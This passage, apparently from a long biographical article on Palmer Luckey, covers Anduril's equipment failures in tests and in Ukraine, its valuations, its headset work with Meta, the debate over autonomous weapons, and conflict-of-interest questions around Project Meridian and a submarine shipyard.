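Taiwan is a smaller customer, whose army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. In July 2024, China sanctioned Anduril and its executives over arms sales to Taiwan. In December 2025, it sanctioned Luckey by name, along with nine other defence executives, after Washington announced about $11 billion of new arms for the island. The measures freeze any assets he has in China and bar him from entering the country.

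In January 2025, Anduril announced a $1 billion factory near Columbus, Ohio, to build these products in quantity. The company plans for the plant, called Arsenal-1, to cover five million square feet, create about 4,000 jobs and start production in 2026. Grimm told Janes that Anduril designs its factories with few fixed installations, such as large cranes, so that it can double a production line or move it to make room for another product. This reduces the risk of building a factory before the orders arrive, but Anduril still needs enough orders to use the plant's capacity.

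### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

On November 27, 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Shelby Holliday and colleagues into failures of Anduril's equipment. During a Navy exercise that May, sailors were trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice when the boats rejected their inputs and stopped in the water, according to the Journal's account, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of boats affected at more than a dozen. Crews worked overnight and were still towing boats ashore at 9 a.m. In the Navy's follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of safety violations and of misguiding the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software.

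The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that a software fault had stopped the boats, that it fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that exercises combining many companies' systems are the right place to find such problems. Chomsky summarises the company's statement in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril's explanation of the fault is reasonable, but it does not address the sailors' complaint that the company had misguided them.

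The statement also covers the Army's new command software. Early security reviews had found weaknesses in the software, which Anduril said it corrected within weeks. Luckey responded to the Journal's report of a fire during a weapons test in Oregon. According to TBPN Digest (2025), he said that the fire burned 0.0002% of the test site and that Camp Pendleton, a Marine base, has more than 200 fires a year.

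The day after the Journal's article, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described two failed Altius tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One drone dropped from an aircraft and nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second spiralled down soon after. Anduril called these "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. It did not say how those flights had gone, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The Pentagon, which presumably has more information, announced a further purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million on the day of the Eglin test.

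Schimpf told Semafor that established contractors were behind the criticism and would "fight dirty". Rivals may well have helped reporters find these stories, but the sailors' warning and the Air Force's test summary are military documents, and Anduril does not deny that the crashes happened.

Anduril's drones failed in use in Ukraine. Early in the war, the company sent about 40 Ghosts, small reconnaissance helicopters, but Russian jamming of satellite navigation threw them off course. Four people told Reuters that the soldiers were frustrated. Anduril says every drone maker had trouble with jamming. It redesigned the aircraft with Ukrainian advice, it says, and delivered the new model, the Ghost X, in December 2023. A Ghost X spun out of control and crashed during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril attributed the crash to a rotor problem that it has since fixed. An Army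 spokesman said the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold and hot weather but needed better power management in extreme cold.

Anduril also sent Ukraine about 100 Altius drones in 2023. Luckey said in March 2025 that they had destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Garfinkle cites other reports that Altius drones crashed or missed and that Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Anduril says Ukraine still uses them, and Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian Navy is satisfied with a later batch that a British-led fund paid for. Ukraine's armed forces will not comment, citing secrecy laws.

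Schimpf's account is the most useful evidence because it goes against his company's interest. He told Garfinkle that Altius did not suit Ukraine's needs. Anduril had designed it to be launched from aircraft, because American forces usually fight far from their bases, while Ukraine needed something cheap that troops could launch from the ground in large numbers. Luckey's claim may still be true of some strikes, but he has not published evidence for it. The episode also shows a weakness in Anduril's business model, since a company that designs a product before it has a customer can end up with a good one that does not meet the customer's needs.

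Anduril's manufacturing has had accidents too. In 2026 WIRED interviewed 37 current and former employees and contractors, and reported that an engineer burned his hand when an igniter misfired while he was wearing gloves not rated for fire. An Anduril spokesperson said it would not be productive to respond, according to Briefly's *Anduril's Real War Is With Itself*. In late June a rocket motor exploded during a test at Anduril's Mississippi factory. Nobody was hurt, and the company called it routine. The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026) adds that insiders said the rocket programme was already behind schedule.

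### What investors are paying for

None of this put investors off. A former head of engineering recalls in Colossus that Anduril's valuation was $250 million in the autumn of 2018, when it had about 20 employees. It passed $1 billion in 2019 and reached $4.6 billion in 2021. The table shows the deals since 2024. Revenue was $2.2 billion in 2025, and the company projects $4.3 billion for 2026. The 2024 figure, from Faster Than Normal's *The Sword in the Stone*, is approximate.

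| Date | Deal | New money for Anduril | Valuation | Revenue that year | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Funding round | $1.5 billion | $14 billion | about $1 billion | 14 |
| June 2025 | Funding round | $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 14 |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $5 billion | $61 billion | $4.3 billion (projected) | 14 |
| October 2026 | Tender offer | None | about $90 billion | $4.3 billion (projected) | 21 |

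In all three funding rounds, investors valued Anduril at about 14 times its revenue for that year. The valuation doubled each time because revenue was doubling too. The October price broke that pattern, rising by almost half in five months, from $61 billion to $90 billion. Those valuations are 28 and 41 times revenue for 2025, the last full year.

Lockheed Martin was worth $130 billion in July 2026, less than twice its annual sales of more than $70 billion. At the same ratio, Anduril would need revenue of about $50 billion to justify a $90 billion valuation, some 23 times what it had in 2025. If sales keep doubling every year, it will reach that level around 2030. It would need less revenue if its profit margins were higher than Lockheed's, but it has yet to make a profit. Buyers at this price are betting that Anduril will become one of the world's largest arms companies within a few years.

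The $90 billion valuation is also weaker evidence than the earlier ones. In a tender offer, employees sell shares they already own, so Anduril gets no new money. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, reports a price of $94.80 a share and a limit on sales of about $1.3 billion. That limit is about 1.4% of the company, and the valuation applies the same price to the rest. Anduril has confirmed the $90 billion figure.

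The $100 billion valuation given in some reports comes from *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026). Jeans and Wang reported in July that the company was discussing a new round, possibly in two stages, with the second at a higher price if Anduril met financial targets. The company said it had decided nothing, and the round does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. Luckey has said he wants to list Anduril on the stock market eventually, but Schimpf says there is no hurry.

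## Work with Meta again and a role at the Pentagon, 2025–2026

Luckey returned to headsets by taking over a US Army programme that had given Microsoft years of trouble. The programme, called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), was meant to produce an augmented-reality headset that lays maps, markers and night-vision images over the wearer's view. The Army had chosen Microsoft, which already sold an augmented-reality headset called the HoloLens to businesses.

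### How Anduril got the Army's headset

The Army gave Microsoft a $480 million contract for prototypes in 2018. In March 2021 it signed a production contract with the company for more than 120,000 headsets over ten years, with a ceiling of almost $22 billion, or about $180,000 per headset including support.

In a 2022 field test, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. According to the Pentagon's testing office, more than 80% of those who felt discomfort felt it within three hours. The display also gave off a glow that an enemy could see from a distance. Business Insider quoted one tester: "The devices would have gotten us killed." Congress then refused the Army $400 million for 6,900 more headsets but allowed it $40 million to develop a better one.

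Anduril joined the programme in September 2024, when it connected its Lattice software to Microsoft's headset. In February 2025 the two companies announced that Anduril would take over development and production and Microsoft would supply cloud computing. In his post on the takeover, Luckey wrote that displays for soldiers had been in Anduril's original pitch to investors.

Anduril did not gain $22 billion in orders this way, because the Army was already planning a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), and opened the work to other companies. In September 2025, the Army gave Anduril $159 million to develop a prototype. Rivet Industries, a much younger company, got $195 million, so Anduril still has to beat a competitor before it can supply the Army in quantity.

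### What Anduril and Meta are building

On May 29, 2025, Anduril and Meta announced that they would make headsets and related equipment for the US military and its allies. UploadVR's *Palmer Luckey's Anduril Partners With Meta To Build Military XR Devices* reports that they had already submitted a joint white paper for SBMC. Their first product is EagleEye, a helmet with a built-in display, sensors and computer. Anduril contributes Lattice and fits the parts together, and Meta contributes display technology and AI from its consumer business.

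The companies did not say exactly which of Meta's components EagleEye would use. When Luckey explained the deal to the journalist Ashlee Vance, he singled out Meta's silicon carbide lenses, which Meta had used in Orion, its prototype augmented-reality glasses. Silicon carbide is a crystal that bends light more strongly than glass.

Silicon carbide helps with Luckey's old problem of a narrow field of view. Glasses of this kind carry the picture through a waveguide, a thin clear plate in which light bounces between the two faces until a fine grating releases it toward the eye. The plate can trap light only over a limited range of angles, and that range grows with the material's refractive index *n*, which measures how strongly it bends light. If light can strike the faces at up to 75 degrees from the perpendicular, the widest view *F* that a simple plate can carry satisfies 2 sin(*F*/2) = *n*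 sin 75° − 1. This gives about 43 degrees for glass with an index of 1.8 and about 98 degrees for silicon carbide, whose index is about 2.6. Real designs differ from this ideal, and Orion's view is 70 degrees measured diagonally.

The drawback is the price. Meta said in 2024 that it would have had to charge more than $10,000 for Orion, largely because nobody makes optical-grade silicon carbide on a commercial scale. An army can pay that much, and UploadVR points out that military orders could create the supply chain Meta needs for cheaper consumer glasses. This possibility gives Meta a reason to join besides the Army's money.

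EagleEye is supposed to show a soldier where teammates are, even behind a wall, and to mark threats that a drone or another soldier has found. The wearer can also study a three-dimensional map of a mission, watch video from a drone and direct the drone. Sensors on the helmet cover the sides and rear. Many of these features depend on data sent by radio, so the helmet will be much less useful if an enemy jams the signal.

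Luckey wants EagleEye to accept several kinds of display, including ones from companies that do not work with Anduril. He told Vance that he was thinking of "outfitting the entire armed forces" rather than 10,000 or 20,000 units. When Anduril showed the helmet publicly in October 2025, it planned to deliver only about 100 to the Army in the second quarter of 2026.

Anduril and Meta said in May 2025 that they had paid for the joint work with private money. That fits Anduril's usual model, but since September the Army has been paying for part of the development through the $159 million award.

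### Peace with Meta

The partnership would have seemed unlikely even in early 2024, when Andrew Bosworth, by then Meta's chief technology officer, was still arguing in public with Luckey and John Carmack over whether politics had caused Luckey's dismissal. Bosworth conceded during the argument that he was "working with secondhand information".

Bosworth apologised that October. He wrote that he had looked into the matter and found that he "was misinformed", but that this was no excuse. Luckey accepted the apology and said the people responsible for his "ouster and internal/external smear campaign" had since left Meta. A few days earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had invited him to try Orion. Zuckerberg also told Tablet magazine that he had "a huge amount of respect" for Luckey, had been sad to see him go and hoped they could work together again.

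Business probably helped the two sides reconcile. Luckey told Vance in May 2025 that the partnership had been in preparation for almost a year, so the companies were talking months before Bosworth apologised. Luckey's remark about who had left Meta is generous to Zuckerberg, who ran the company in 2017 and still does. None of the statements UploadVR quotes gives a reason for the firing. Bosworth admitted he had been wrong about the firing, which weakens his earlier claim that politics had nothing to do with it, but he did not say what he had learned.

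At the launch, Luckey said, "I am glad to be working with Meta once again." He also said he could now use what he had made before the sale of Oculus, what he and Facebook had made together, and what each had made since.

### Luckey's case for autonomous weapons

A headset that lets one soldier direct several drones is useful only if the drones can do much of the work themselves. Luckey wants some of them to be autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing each step. He has become one of their best-known defenders.

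Luckey defends autonomous weapons on moral grounds by comparing them with the weapons that armies already use. On *60 Minutes* in May 2025, he said there was no moral high ground in a land mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. The choice, he said, is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", since armies will not give up weapons altogether. He made the same point on Fox News that December. He believes decisions about killing are so serious that they require the best technology available, even if worse technology lets people say that they never let a robot decide who lives and who dies.

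Luckey expects precise weapons to spare civilians. In a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, he asked what moral victory there was in using bigger bombs because the rules forbid a weapon that can strike accurately despite Russian or Chinese jamming. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its operator, and if the enemy jams that link, the drone must either operate on its own or fail.

Luckey holds that a person, not the machine, must be responsible for the decision to use a weapon, as a commander is for a minefield or a homing missile. US policy at the time of the *60 Minutes* interview was similar. A 2023 Pentagon directive did not ban autonomous weapons but required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

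His last argument concerns China. He opened a TED talk in April 2025 with an imagined Chinese attack on Taiwan in which American forces run out of weapons. He argues that the United States cannot match China's shipyards and factories with a few expensive ships and aircraft, so it needs large numbers of cheaper machines, and it cannot train a pilot for each one. He also told *60 Minutes* that America should stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store", arming its allies so well that nobody wants to attack them.

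### What critics object to

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calls machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", and wants a treaty to ban them. Luckey's comparison of these weapons to land mines is a poor answer to him. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, partly because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, so the comparison could as easily support banning autonomous weapons too. Luckey also leaves out the option of an accurate weapon that waits for a person to approve each target. His best reply to that is that an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and the person, but this applies only where the enemy is able to do so.

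Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that courts could seldom convict a commander for an unlawful killing that the commander neither intended nor could foresee, and that programmers and manufacturers would usually escape liability too. Luckey's rule that somebody must answer for the weapon does not solve this problem, because an army can name a responsible officer in advance without ensuring that the law can hold that officer to account for what the software did. The problem is much larger for a weapon that looks for people in a town than for one that hunts only warships in a stretch of open sea.

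The computer scientist Stuart Russell regards cheap anti-personnel drones as potential weapons of mass destruction, because a small group can launch thousands at once if none needs an operator. The same capability is central to Luckey's plan, because he thinks it would deter China. Luckey answers that America's adversaries will build these weapons anyway, and he has accused them of a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to talk Western countries out of using AI in weapons. Russell's case for a treaty depends on whether governments could check that others were obeying it, which is hard when a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software.

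Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy, warns in *Army of None* (2018) that a fault in an autonomous system can repeat itself in every copy before anyone intervenes. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Navy exercise of May 2025, when Anduril's software stopped the drone boats. Luckey says Anduril's weapons have a kill switch that lets a person intervene. But he also says weapons need autonomy because of jamming, which would make a switch that works by radio of little use.

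Luckey's argument is strongest when he compares a particular autonomous weapon with the cruder one it would replace. His broader claim about civilians is a prediction that depends on how well the software recognises its targets in combat, and Anduril has published little that would let outsiders judge this. He also sells the weapons, although that does not make his arguments wrong.

### Project Meridian

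On September 30, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced Project Meridian, a study of the technology that American forces will need in future wars. Luckey is co-directing it with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is facilitating the project, and experts from universities, industry and policy institutes will support it, according to IANS's *Elon Musk to co-lead Pentagon study on future of warfare* (2026).

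As announced, the job is advisory. The co-directors have 120 days, until January 28, 2027, to produce a public report with a classified annex. Hegseth said the study was "not about developing new strategies or new policies", but the work is closely related to purchasing. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the team must identify weapons and technologies and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. Hegseth's memo lists autonomy, robotics and artificial intelligence among the fields that matter most, and Anduril sells products in all three.

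Luckey has a clear conflict of interest, whatever his motives, because he can recommend the kinds of equipment his company makes and owns shares that would gain if the Pentagon took the advice. Hegseth also told the armed services to be ready to connect their own research on future warfare to the project, which could let Luckey see their plans before his competitors do. Musk is in a similar position, since his company SpaceX is a large military contractor. In the same speech, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants in place by October 2027 and which will presumably need the sort of machines Anduril builds.

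The ethics rules that apply to Luckey depend on his legal status. A federal criminal law, section 208 of title 18, bars government employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver or qualify for an exemption. It also covers "special government employees", who serve for no more than 130 days a year, a limit that a 120-day project would meet. But the law applies only to "particular matters", which focus on specific parties or a definable group such as one industry. It might therefore cover advice to buy a certain type of drone but not a general study of future war.

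If Luckey works for an outside body instead, section 208 would not normally apply to him. This is a real possibility, because Stanciuc reports that Michael will commission the study through a partner organisation, which Hegseth's memo does not name. Procurement rules would then matter more. They aim to stop a contractor from helping to write the requirements for a product and then competing to supply it. Officials can require safeguards or exclude the company from the later contract. Publishing the report would also help, because readers will be able to see whether it favours Anduril's products, but they will not be able to read the classified annex.

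### The submarine shipyard

On October 6, six days after Hegseth's speech, Anduril announced a shipyard near Baltimore and a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion. Gomes and Tiwary (2026) report in *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* that Anduril will invest $3.7 billion of its own money. The yard, Arsenal-2, will make large sections of Virginia-class attack submarines for the established shipbuilders General Dynamics Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding to assemble.

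The Navy will pay as Anduril demonstrates production, according to MarineLink's *US Navy, Anduril Unveil $6.6B Shipyard Plan for Submarine Parts Production* (2026), and the yard should begin operating in 2030. Anduril thus carries much of the early risk, as it does with its drones, but it has far less experience in shipbuilding. The government will also own part of the yard, making it Anduril's partner as well as its customer. President Trump put the government's share at about 40%, according to Williams (2026) in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*.

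The timing drew immediate attention. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Anduril nets $2.9 billion US Navy submarine shipyard contract* that Luckey's appointment had put the company "under fresh scrutiny". The Pentagon responded that there was "really nothing to see here", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts*.

Schimpf replies that Anduril wins its work on merit. The Air Force's drone programme is evidence for his claim, since the company won its place there under President Biden. It is weaker evidence in the case of the shipyard, which is a different kind of business.

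No public evidence links Luckey's role in Meridian to the shipyard contract. The dates make a direct link unlikely, because the two sides could hardly have negotiated a $6.6 billion project on a 187-acre site in six days. The appointment and the contract may both reflect the administration's good opinion of Anduril, but that would be much harder to prove or rule out. The conflict of interest in Meridian concerns the contracts that may follow the report and does not depend on the shipyard.

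### Other companies

Luckey also owns businesses outside Anduril. ModRetro, named after the web forum he started as a teenager, sells the Chromatic, a handheld console that plays Game Boy cartridges. He co-founded Erebor, a bank for technology companies and their investors. Federal regulators gave it preliminary approval in October 2025.
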